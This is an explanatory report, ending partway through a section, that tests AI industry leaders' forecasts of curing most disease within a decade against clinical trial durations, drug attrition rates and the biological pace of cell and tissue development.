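# How Fast Could AI Transform Medicine? Biological and Clinical Limits

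## What is promised for medicine after powerful AI, and how can time test it?

A new medicine must go through laboratory work, animal studies, several rounds of trials in people and a regulator's review before doctors can prescribe it. PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby group, estimates that this takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, a Reuters story published by CNA in November 2026. Since 2024, the heads of some leading AI companies have predicted that their technology will speed up this work enough to overcome most diseases, and perhaps aging, within about a decade. The most detailed of these predictions concerns powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms leading human experts in most fields and can run research on its own. How much such a system could discover is largely conjecture. The predicted timeline is easier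 to check, because researchers have measured how fast cells divide and diseases progress, and a forecast with a date leaves time for only a limited number of studies that must wait for these processes.

### The forecasts and their dates

The fullest statement of what powerful AI could do for medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei predicts that in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, biology and medicine will make the progress that human researchers would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. He pictures this AI as millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies have no bodies, but they can direct laboratory robots and people through a computer.

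Amodei says this progress would let medicine reliably prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. Cancer deaths and new cancers would each fall by 95% or more. Doctors would prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most genetic disease and most mental illness, and treat heart disease and diabetes much better than they do now. The human lifespan would double, to about 150 years. He adds that some rare cancers may persist, that the damage Alzheimer's has already done may be very difficult to reverse, and that eradicating infections worldwide depends on poverty as well as on science. He also says that he used no rigorous method and expects to be wrong in the details.

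Amodei's reasoning does not fully support his cancer forecast. He notes that cancer death rates have dropped by about 2% a year for a few decades, and infers that a century at this pace would eliminate most of the disease. At that rate, however, 36% of the original death rate would remain after 50 years and 13% after 100, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. AI would therefore have to improve on the trend as well as compress it into less time. He bases his lifespan forecast on the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, but concedes that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, which is a different task from slowing aging. For lifespans beyond 150, he mentions "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life for every year that passes, but he gives no date for it and no assurance that biology permits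 it.

In 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which would mean his whole list could be completed between 2031 and 2036. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcript in *We are near the end of the exponential*), he put the chance of its arrival within ten years at 90%. If it arrived in 2035, the list would be completed between 2040 and 2045.

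His latest statements leave out the condition. In September 2026 he posted that it would be "possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*. In November he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* reports. Counted from when he made them, both predictions have a final deadline in 2036, the latest year in his 2024 forecast. Later in November, at Anthropic's stock-market debut, he promised much less. CNA reports that he acknowledged that trials and experiments will still take time, and said he hoped that "fewer families miss a cure by a few years".

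Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to NDTV, he suggested that AI could cure all diseases within a decade. By February 2026 he was vaguer and allowed more time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, quotes him as expecting a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, in which medicine "won't look like it does today". That prediction is too vague to test with statistics. Amodei's 95% fall in cancer deaths is one of the few promises here that could be checked against a national death register.

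### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. Using the economic concept of marginal returns, he argues that extra intelligence helps a project only until something else becomes scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes. The limits he names in biology are the speed of the physical world, the supply of clean data and the complexity of living systems, joined by legal and social constraints once human trials begin.

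His estimate is based on his view that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and immune cells reprogrammed to attack a cancer. He believes a shortage of talent limits their number. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many were also made later than they could have been. Biologists had known of the CRISPR sequences in bacterial DNA since the 1980s, but it took some 25 years for anyone to realize that the immune system they belong to could be used for general gene editing. Since most such discoveries do not depend on one another, many AI scientists could pursue hundreds of them at once. The AI in this argument is a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments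 rather than only analyzing data people have already gathered.

Amodei limits his predicted speedup to a factor of ten for two reasons. Each experiment has a latency, the time it takes from start to answer, and running more experiments in parallel does not shorten it. Researchers must also repeat and revise experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He is therefore "very skeptical" that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, although he is open to a thousand years' worth in five to ten years.

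He attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to the need to measure drugs that hardly work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a huge study can detect so small a gain with confidence. Drugs with large effects get through trials faster. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about two would have been enough. He therefore allows roughly one year, from start to finish, for a very good drug and assumes that developers will need "a few tries". Better animal and cell models, or simulations, might reduce the number of tries.

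*Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty's reply, published by Asimov Press, shares the ambition but doubts the starting point. McCarty argues that many of the bottlenecks in biology are biophysical rather than computational, and that the data that would let an AI skip experiments must itself come from experiments. Biologists cannot reliably predict whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*; they have to try it. He also cites Sam Rodriques, a laboratory head whose group took six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects. The history of CRISPR does support Amodei on the value of insight, since the raw material was available for decades. But McCarty's examples suggest that an AI would still spend part of its first years collecting data, which would use up some of the window.

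### Many answers at once, and answers in sequence

What Amodei calls "massive parallelism" produces more answers per year, but it doesn't speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a research program lasts W years and each round of design, testing and results takes L years. The program can complete at most W/L rounds in sequence. N teams working at the same time can produce up to N × W/L results, but they don't raise the limit on sequential rounds. A ten-year program has time for ten one-year rounds or two five-year rounds, and adding a thousand laboratories doesn't change either number.

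The optimist's best reply is that developers can partly replace sequential work with parallel work, testing all their candidates in the first round instead of one after another. If each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of working, and the chances are independent, then testing 20 together gives an 88% chance of at least one success. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes independence. Twenty drugs based on the same mistaken theory of Alzheimer's will probably all fail, and researchers may discover the better theory only after seeing those failures.

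Fewer and shorter rounds help more directly. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk told Reuters that AI had cut the number of cycles it needs to design, make and test new molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four, as CNA reports. Together, these cuts shorten the sequence from about 64 weeks to 12. These are laboratory cycles, and a round that includes a trial in people takes much longer.

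Amodei's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the length of a round. Three successive tries fit the window if each takes one year, but not if each takes five, for a total of fifteen. His own account also adds steps that must happen in order, because a new tool has to exist before researchers can use it to find the cause of a disease, and they must understand the cause before designing a drug against it. A tool on the scale of CRISPR that appears in the eighth year would count toward his "50–100 years of progress", but most of the cures it makes possible would come after the tenth.

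### What one round contains

Drug development usually begins with a target, most often a protein involved in the disease. Chemists or biologists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, and the most promising one becomes a candidate. Preclinical work tests the candidate in cells and animals, mainly for toxicity and signs of benefit. Human testing follows in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists their usual dimensions, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

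| Stage | Main question | Participants | Usual length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and with what side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

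The company then applies for approval, and the regulator reviews the evidence. The shares in the last column, multiplied together, imply that only six or seven of every hundred candidates entering Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Drug developers call this loss attrition, and because of it, a plan for a new cure has to allow for more than one try.

Most large confirming trials are randomized, meaning that chance decides which patients receive the new drug and which join the control arm, a comparison group that receives a placebo or the existing treatment. Before the trial starts, its designers choose an endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge the drug. A clinical endpoint is something patients experience, such as a stroke or death. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as cholesterol or tumor size, that changes sooner and stands in for the clinical endpoint. Some trials are event-driven,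 meaning that they end when a set number of outcomes has occurred, however long that takes. Their result is often a hazard ratio, the rate of the outcome among patients given the drug divided by the rate in the control arm, so 0.5 means half the rate.

Biology, statistics and institutions all delay this process. Biological delay is the time a body takes to change. Statistical delay is the time it takes to collect enough outcomes to tell a real effect from chance. Institutional delay is the time spent on recruitment, contracts, paperwork and review. Adding participants to a trial requires more recruiting and shortens only the statistical delay. Suppose a trial needs 300 heart attacks, in a population where 2% of people have one each year. Ignoring any effect of the drug, a trial with 10,000 participants would reach that total in 18 months, and one with 20,000 would reach it in nine. But if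 the drug works by shrinking deposits in the arteries over two years, the larger trial would end before the drug had time to act, and the drug may well appear to fail.

Amodei's case about trials addresses two of the three sources of delay. Large effects reduce the statistical delay, and he attributes the gap between the nine months the COVID vaccines took and the two he thinks they should have taken to institutions. Removing these delays would not shorten the time a treatment needs to alter a slow disease. He acknowledges this difficulty for aging, which plays out over decades, and hopes for reliable biomarkers.

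### Four meanings of "cured"

Announcements about AI and medicine often fail to distinguish between four events that may be years apart: a candidate drug exists, a trial shows that it works, a regulator approves it, and most of the patients who need it receive it. Hassabis's suggestion that AI could compress a decade of drug discovery into weeks, which NDTV also reports, is about the first event. "Elimination of most cancer" requires the last, and then more time for death rates to fall. Amodei addresses part of this gap by arguing that medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them, a better record than that of many other technologies.

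So far AI has mainly affected the first of these events. CNA reports that researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing in March 2026, most of them at an early stage, up from about 117 eight months earlier. As of October 2026, the FDA had fully approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval, zasocitinib, awaits a decision in early 2027, but there is dispute over whether it counts as such a drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

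A pill that prevents Alzheimer's could exist by the second year after powerful AI arrives. Even if it worked from the first dose, its makers might not be able to distinguish it from a useless pill until enough untreated people had fallen ill.

### What the doubters dispute

Drug executives have bluntly disputed the promised dates. Aliza Apple, who runs a program at Eli Lilly that shares the company's AI models with smaller firms, argued in the CNA story that claims of curing all disease overstate what the technology can do now, and suggested that AI leaders cure one disease before discussing the others. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, said in the Mint article that a tech leader's claim of curing 90% of disease in seven years was "complete BS". He said that Vertex had let roughly 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds and that none had produced a working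 drug. That is fair evidence about recent AI tools, but it is less relevant to Amodei's 2024 forecast, which assumes a system able to direct the whole course of research.

Some objections rest on how little is known about biology. Vas Narasimhan, who heads Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, says that science understands only about 5% of what happens in the human body and that AI will not cure cancer within a decade (Kahan, 2026, in Hebrew). Eli Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, likens humanity to "a toddler in the language of biology" (Angelo, 2026). The news site Transformer explains that AlphaFold is a poor precedent because DeepMind could train it on a huge, clean set of known protein structures and check its answers with established methods, and nothing comparable exists for cancer. An AI as capable as the one Amodei describes might fill such gaps sooner than these critics expect,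 since it would run the experiments that produce the missing data.

More intelligence does less to answer the objection about trials. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei’s* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post in which Ricks called randomized proof in humans "the long pole in the tent." It also quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health but considers the ten-year goal impossible. Both sides have commercial interests: Amodei made his November promise in a video tied to a $1.5 trillion share offering, and established drugmakers gain if investors believe that decades of experience are indispensable. Alex Zhavoronkov has less reason to play down AI, since he founded Insilico Medicine, which uses it to design drugs. He took the company's experimental pain pill himself and gave blood 32 times in less than a week. Asked about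 the hope that AI will disrupt human trials, he answered, "In reality, no freaking way," as quoted in Mint's *This biotech used AI to make a new pain drug*.

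## How long does a new drug take today, and what does AI shorten?

Amodei allows about one year for a very good drug to get through its trials. The average time from the start of Phase 1 to approval is 10.5 years, according to BIO, the trade association of the American biotechnology industry. So far AI has saved time mostly before Phase 1, while chemists are still looking for a molecule worth testing.

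### Stage by stage

Trials are the best-documented part of the process because US law has required companies to register them since 2007. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) analyzed 185,994 trials from January 2000 to October 2015 and calculated most of their durations from recorded start and end dates. BIO's average covers 2011 to 2020 and draws on 9,704 development programs. Seiffert (2016) reported the average for the regulator's review from an earlier BIO study covering 2006 to 2015.

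Figures for the early years are less reliable because nobody registers the start of a laboratory project. They come from companies' own accounts, such as the Novartis average that CNA reports, or from industry rules of thumb, such as the one in a Next Web article (2026).

| Stage | Length | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Project start to candidate | 3–4 years | Novartis's average before recent AI tools (CNA); rule of thumb (The Next Web) |
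| Phase 1 | 1.6 years | Median trial (Wong and colleagues) |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 years | Median trial (Wong and colleagues) |
| Phase 3 | 3.8 years | Median trial (Wong and colleagues) |
| Regulator's review | 1.6 years | Average (Seiffert) |
| Start of Phase 1 to approval | 10.5 years | Average (BIO) |

The three phases and the review add up to 9.9 years, close to BIO's 10.5. The match is partly luck, because medians and averages do not strictly add, phases can overlap, and programs often sit idle between them. With three or four years of earlier work, the whole path takes about 14 years. Slides published by ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, give a consistent range of 11 to 16 years from first patent filing or first human subject to launch. None of these totals includes the search for the target, which may go back decades in university laboratories and has no clear starting date.

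The medians for Phases 1 and 2 are longer than the FDA's guide figures, and the median for Phase 3 is near the top of the FDA's range. This is probably because a trial's recorded dates cover the time spent enrolling people as well as the time each person takes part. The medians also combine diseases with very different trial times. Wong and colleagues found that cancer drugs typically spent 13.1 years in trials, compared with 5.9 to 7.2 years for other drugs.

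### How many candidates survive

Most candidates never finish this path. In BIO's data, 52% of programs moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 29% from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 58% from Phase 3 to an application. Regulators approved 91% of those applications. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 7.9% chance of approval. Wong and colleagues estimated 13.8%, and most of the difference comes from how they counted.

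Trial databases are incomplete. For example, a drug may appear in Phase 1 and Phase 3 with no record of Phase 2. Wong and colleagues assumed that such a drug had passed Phase 2 and counted it as a success there. Most earlier studies counted only recorded phases, which underestimates the success rate because a drug that appears in a later phase must have passed the missing one. When Wong and colleagues applied the earlier method to their own data, their estimated success rate fell from 13.8% to 6.9%.

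Definitions affect success rates as much as missing records do. Companies often test one drug against several diseases, and each disease counts as a separate program. A drug that fails against nine cancers and is approved for a tenth therefore has a 10% success rate by program. Counting only the leading disease for each drug raised the rate in Wong and colleagues' data to 21.6%. For rare diseases, BIO's earlier study found a 25% success rate, whereas Wong and colleagues found 6.2%, largely because BIO had left out rare cancers. Some studies also set a deadline. *The endless frontier?*, a 2020 study of research productivity, generally counts a project as advancing only if it reaches the next phase within four years, so a slow success can be counted as a failure.

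The ranking of diseases by approval rate is more useful than any single rate. By Wong and colleagues' method, 3.4% of cancer programs reached approval, compared with 15.0% for disorders of the brain and nervous system, 25.5% for heart and circulatory disease, and 33.4% for vaccines against infections. That is about one approval for every 29 cancer programs and one for every three vaccine programs. The original article contained wrong figures for the step from Phase 2 to Phase 3, which Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Corrigendum*, attributed to a formatting problem in Excel. They listed no errors in the overall rates by disease.

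Cancer, for which Amodei makes one of his most precise promises, therefore combines the longest trials with the lowest success rate.

### What drug companies say AI has saved

Fiona Marshall, Novartis's president of biomedical research, told Reuters that the company's average time from project start to drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years, CNA reports. AstraZeneca claims to have halved the time to identify molecular structures that could become drugs, according to Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’*. Matt Truppo, who leads computational research at Sanofi, is more cautious and expects AI to shorten early discovery by 20 to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five.

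The largest figure comes from the investment bank TD Cowen, which surveyed 80 industry leaders and insiders and found best-case savings of "as much as 70%" in preclinical time and cost, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

All these figures may be unreliable because companies chose what to report, often to investors, and nobody ran the same projects without AI for comparison. A faster average could also mean that a company had picked easier projects. Still, several rivals report similar savings in the same stage, and the Novartis figure is an average rather than one impressive example, so a saving of a year or more in early discovery is believable.

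The savings are usually smaller in human trials. *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions* (Fick and Erman, 2026) describes companies saving weeks by using AI to find trial sites and draft documents for regulators. When Novartis planned a 14,000-person trial of its cholesterol drug Leqvio, AI helped turn a four-to-six-week site selection process into a two-hour meeting. GSK hopes to run all its trials 15% faster with a mix of digital and AI tools. Saving a month is useful, but it is a small fraction of the 46 months that a median Phase 3 trial lasts.

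Sanofi reported a much larger saving on lunsekimig, an asthma treatment. According to CNA, the company gained at least a year because AI-enabled modeling let it skip a human dose-finding study entirely, instead of just speeding up the office work around it.

### How much faster the whole path can get

Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for the gain from speeding up one part of a longer job. If f is the share of the total time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, the speed-up of the whole is

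S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The first term in the denominator is the time taken by the steps that were not sped up, and the second is the time still needed for the steps that were. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes.

Suppose discovery and preclinical work take up 40% of the path, which is a generous estimate. If AI did all of it instantly, f/s would be zero and the whole path would be 1/0.6, or 1.67, times faster. The durations in the table suggest a smaller share, about 3.5 years out of 14, or 25%. Instant discovery and preclinical work would then make the whole path only 1.33 times faster.

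| Change to the early stage | Whole path, if early work is 25% | Whole path, if early work is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.14 times faster | 1.25 times faster |
| 70% less time | 1.21 times faster | 1.39 times faster |
| No time at all | 1.33 times faster | 1.67 times faster |

Novartis's reported saving of 12 to 18 months would shorten a 14-year path by between 7% and 11%.

The formula can also be used to test forecasts. Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, thinks new AI models could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. That would save four or five years, but the search for a candidate takes only three or four, so trials would have to be shorter too. Amodei's one-year drug would require a far greater change, because about ten years would remain even if discovery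 were instant.

The formula describes the time one drug takes, so it doesn't limit how many drugs companies can develop at once. It also treats the trial years as fixed unless someone speeds them up directly, but the Sanofi case suggests that better knowledge at the start can make a later study unnecessary. Optimists can reasonably argue that AI's largest effect will come from avoiding studies in this way.

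### Eroom's law

Earlier improvements in the pharmaceutical industry's tools did not stop new drugs from becoming more expensive to develop. According to The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, the biotechnologist Jack Scannell and his colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over six decades, the cost of a new drug rose about a hundredfold. Scannell named the pattern Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a computer chip.

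Over the same decades, researchers learned to make proteins in engineered cells, sequence genomes and screen huge numbers of molecules by machine. The price of DNA sequencing fell sharply. Yet regulators still approve only about 50 new drugs a year. Skeptics ask why AI should succeed where these tools did not.

Eroom's law describes a trend without explaining it, and it does not prove that the earlier tools were useless, since costs might have risen even faster without them. The Century of Biology, a newsletter by a biotech investor, attributes the trend mostly to clinical trials. George Yancopoulos recalls that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when he co-founded the drugmaker Regeneron in 1988. It can now cost as much as $500,000. A 2024 report for the US health department put laboratory and animal work at only 7% of direct spending on a successful drug, and Phases 1 to 3 at about 68%. Even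 if discovery were free, most of that spending would remain. Ben Liu, who runs the drug development company Formation Bio, once pitched a promising candidate to a large drugmaker and was told that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop.

Researchers disagree about whether the trend still holds. Scannell's extended analysis found that it does, while *The endless frontier?* argues that productivity has recently increased. Wong and colleagues found that success rates fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then recovered, although they warn that their method overstates the last year of the recovery. In any case, Eroom's law describes the cost of developing drugs, not the time it takes. A drug can become a hundred times more expensive to develop without taking a hundred times longer, and reducing the cost would not necessarily make drugs arrive sooner.

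### Could AI pick drugs that fail less often?

The best reason to think AI could overcome Eroom's law is that it might improve the drug candidates themselves. Most of the money in drug development goes on failures, so a tool that prevents them is worth more than one that produces molecules faster. Some earlier tools did this. The Century of Biology notes that drugs are two to three times more likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports their targets, and that biologics (drugs made from living cells) succeed about twice as often as conventional small molecules. Wong and colleagues found that programs that used a biological marker to choose patients had a 10.3% chance of approval, compared with 5.5% for programs that did not. None of these comparisons proves cause and effect, but together they make a doubling of success rates look plausible.

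In a 2026 paper led by Andreas Bender, the physician and writer David Shaywitz and his co-authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of drug development. They found that raising success in Phase 2, where developers usually learn whether a drug works in patients, helped most, as Shaywitz explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). AI researchers, however, have concentrated on finding molecules that bind to a target, because they have plenty of training data for it. A molecule can bind perfectly to a target that has little to do with the disease, and cell and animal tests often fail to reveal the mistake. Bender and his co-authors called AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited", as quoted by Primack and Rychlewski in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026).

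Direct evidence on AI-derived drugs is limited. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted drugs from AI-focused companies that had finished a phase by the end of 2023. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded. With only ten drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the observed 40% is not clear evidence of an improvement over BIO's 29%. The Phase 1 result is more solid and suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that people tolerate, but it is little evidence of whether those molecules treat disease.

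The March 2026 count included 129 candidates from 69 companies. They may show whether such drugs succeed more often, but not soon, because most are at an early stage. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count, told Reuters he didn't know whether they would, and he did not expect regulators to approve them any faster.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has produced one of the most encouraging results. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, and the company used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In June 2025, Insilico published positive results in *Nature Medicine* from a Phase 2a trial, a small early test of whether a drug works (Dubach, *AI can now design drugs in seconds*). The trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of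 three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to check safety. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98 milliliters on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. Each group had only about 18 people, though, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. A larger, longer trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real and whether it lasts.

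Recursion, another company built around AI, tested a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Its mid-stage trial found the drug safe but produced little evidence that it worked, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis runs alongside Google DeepMind, has no trial results. It has raised $5 billion, and Hassabis has promised to have a drug in trials by the end of 2026. In November, The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans* still described that as a goal. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announces even newer programs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

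### What fewer failures would change

Narasimhan also thinks that AI could double the share of drugs that succeed, from 8% to 16%. If the whole improvement came in Phase 2, BIO's success rate for that phase would have to rise from 28.9% to 57.8%, with the other phases unchanged.

| | Now | With Phase 2 success doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase 1 | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| Drugs entering Phase 1 per approval | 12.7 | 6.4 |
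| Drugs entering Phase 3 per approval | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Direct cost per approval (now = 100) | 100 | about 65 |
| Average time from Phase 1 to approval | 10.5 years | 10.5 years |

Cost falls by about a third rather than half, because each approval still needs the same number of Phase 3 trials, which are the most expensive. The estimate uses figures from the 2024 government report, as cited in The Century of Biology: about $12 million per drug for laboratory and animal work, roughly $27 million for Phases 1 and 2 together, and $90 million for one Phase 3 trial. Many drugs need more than one Phase 3 trial, which would make the saving smaller.

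Approvals would rise by more. On today's budget, companies could get roughly one and a half times as many drugs approved. If they kept the number of drugs entering Phase 1 the same, approvals would double, but they would have to fund and find patients for twice as many Phase 3 trials.

The last row does not change, because a drug that was always going to succeed takes just as long when fewer other drugs fail. But people waiting for a treatment may get one much sooner. When a drug fails in Phase 2, its developers have typically spent about four years on trials. If the next attempt depends on what they learn from that failure, avoiding it saves more time than Novartis has cut from discovery. If companies were already testing other candidates in parallel, avoiding the failure saves little or no time.

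Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, argues in the Asimov Press essay *Clinic-in-the-Loop* that better drug candidates come partly from earlier trials. Her main example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient, engineer them to recognize a cancer, and put them back. The first versions killed tumor cells in the laboratory but did not last long in patients. Researchers tracked the cells in patients' blood in small trials, most with fewer than ten people, and concluded that the cells lacked a second activation signal. Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested cells with that signal added, and reported in 2011 that the cells had multiplied more than a thousandfold in patients. The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy in 2017, for a form of childhood leukemia, after 82% of the patients in its main trial went into complete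 remission.

This history supports both sides. Immunologists had known for decades that T cells need a second signal, so an AI that had read their work might have included one in the first design and saved years of failure. But June's team had not expected such a small dose to have a visible effect on the cancer, and they found out only when they gave it to a patient.

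## How fast can cells, tissues and animals give an answer?

A bacterium can divide in 20 minutes, while the standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats takes two years. Most preclinical work falls between these extremes. Its pace determines how many times researchers can learn from a result and try again before they give a treatment to a patient.

The figures below for cell division and gene copying come from McCarty. *Species-specific developmental timing is associated with differences in protein stability* (Rayon, Stamataki and colleagues, 2021) gives the motor neuron times. The toxicity figures follow guidelines that regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan share. The other figures are laboratory rules of thumb that vary with the method.

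| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Division of the bacterium *E. coli* | 20 minutes |
| Division of a human cell | About 1 day |
| Copying a gene and putting it into cells | Up to 1 week |
| Turning stem cells into motor neurons | 3 days (mouse), more than a week (human) |
| Turning human stem cells into beating heart cells | 1–2 weeks |
| Gene-editing screen, which switches off thousands of genes to see which ones matter | 3–6 weeks |
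| Tumor study in mice | 1–3 months |
| Maturing a human brain organoid | Several months to a year |
| Breeding a new mouse strain | 6–12 months |
| Long toxicity study | 6 months (rodents), 9 months (other species) |
| Cancer-risk study in rodents | 2 years |

In a decade, a lab could run about 100 five-week screens one after another, but only five two-year studies. Studies of whether a treatment extends an animal's life can take longer than two years.

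The longest animal studies rarely delay a drug today. A company can start short human trials after toxicity studies lasting a few weeks, and run the longer ones alongside Phases 1 and 2. The two-year cancer study in rats applies mainly to drugs that people take for six months or more, and it usually has to finish only before approval. But if trials shrank to the one year that Amodei imagines, this study would become the slowest step for any drug meant for long-term use. Regulators could remove part of that delay. They already waive the study for drugs that treat advanced cancer, and since 2022 their shared guidelines have let companies argue that existing evidence makes it unnecessary.

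Faster-growing organisms can shorten the quickest experiments in the table. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, and estimates that bacteria growing twice as fast would save a day or two in experiments that use them to copy DNA. Researchers who need to know how human tissue behaves cannot switch to a faster-growing organism.

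### Why human cells are slow even in a dish

Human embryos develop more slowly than mouse embryos, and human cells also develop more slowly outside the body. Rayon and colleagues turned mouse and human embryonic stem cells into motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles. The same genes switched on in the same order in both species, but the human cells took about 2.5 times as long.

The team tested several explanations for the human cells' slower development. Adding more of the chemical signal that directs cells toward this fate did not speed them up, so a weak response to the signal did not explain the delay. To test whether the human genes themselves were slower, the researchers used mouse cells carrying a large piece of human chromosome 21, which includes *OLIG2*, a gene that motor neurons need. The human gene switched on after one day, as the mouse version does, instead of the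 two to three days it takes in human cells, which showed that the rest of the cell controlled the timing.

One clear difference was that proteins lasted longer in human cells. Half of the newly made protein had disappeared after 18 to 19 hours, compared with 7.8 hours in mouse cells. When the researchers halved the rate of protein breakdown in a computer model of the mouse cells, the model produced the same sequence of gene activity at a slower pace. Slower protein breakdown is therefore a plausible cause of the slower pace in human cells, though probably not the only one. *Proteasome-dependent protein degradation shapes developmental tempo in mouse and human neural progenitors* later found a smaller difference in protein stability, about 1.5-fold, and a twofold difference in how fast the cells made protein.

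The same pattern appears in the segmentation clock, a cycle of gene activity that times the formation of the segments that later become an embryo's spine. The cycle takes two to three hours in mouse cells and five to six in human cells. Swapping the clock's central gene, *HES7*, between the species does not eliminate the difference, because the chemical reactions involving its protein are slower in human cells. *A stem cell zoo uncovers intracellular scaling of developmental tempo across mammals* (2023) added marmosets, rabbits, cattle and rhinoceroses to the comparison. Across the six species, cycle length tracked the length of embryonic development, not body weight.

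Metabolism, the way cells obtain and use energy, may underlie these reaction speeds. *Old enough to be a model?*, a 2026 review of stem-cell models of the brain, credits Díaz-Cuadros and colleagues with identifying lower metabolic activity and slower protein production as key reasons for the slower human pace. Their experiments, published as *Metabolic regulation of species-specific developmental rates* (2023), reproduced in a dish the twofold difference in developmental rate between mouse and human embryos.

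### How far researchers can speed up human tissue

Early development is two to three times slower in humans than in mice, but human neurons take about ten times as long as mouse neurons to mature, according to *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2024). Transplanting human neurons into a mouse brain doesn't speed them up much. Human neurons from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, need nine months to develop adult-like shapes and connections there, while mouse neurons need four weeks.

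Ciceri and colleagues looked for the cause in chromatin, a cell's DNA together with the proteins that package it. Chemical marks on these proteins help determine which genes the cell can use. The team grew human cortical neurons that all formed at about the same time and followed them for 100 days. As the neurons matured, they gradually made less of certain proteins that regulate chromatin. The team then disabled 21 genes one at a time, mostly those for these regulators. In 12 of the 21 cases, this strengthened the neurons' spontaneous calcium signals, which reflect electrical activity.

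Their most useful result came from using a drug to block EZH2, an enzyme whose marks keep genes silent, from day 12 to day 20, before the neurons had formed. They then washed the drug out and let the cells develop. By day 35, the activity of maturation genes in the treated neurons resembled that in untreated neurons at day 50. At day 30, the treated cells behaved much like the untreated ones, but by day 50 they fired more readily.

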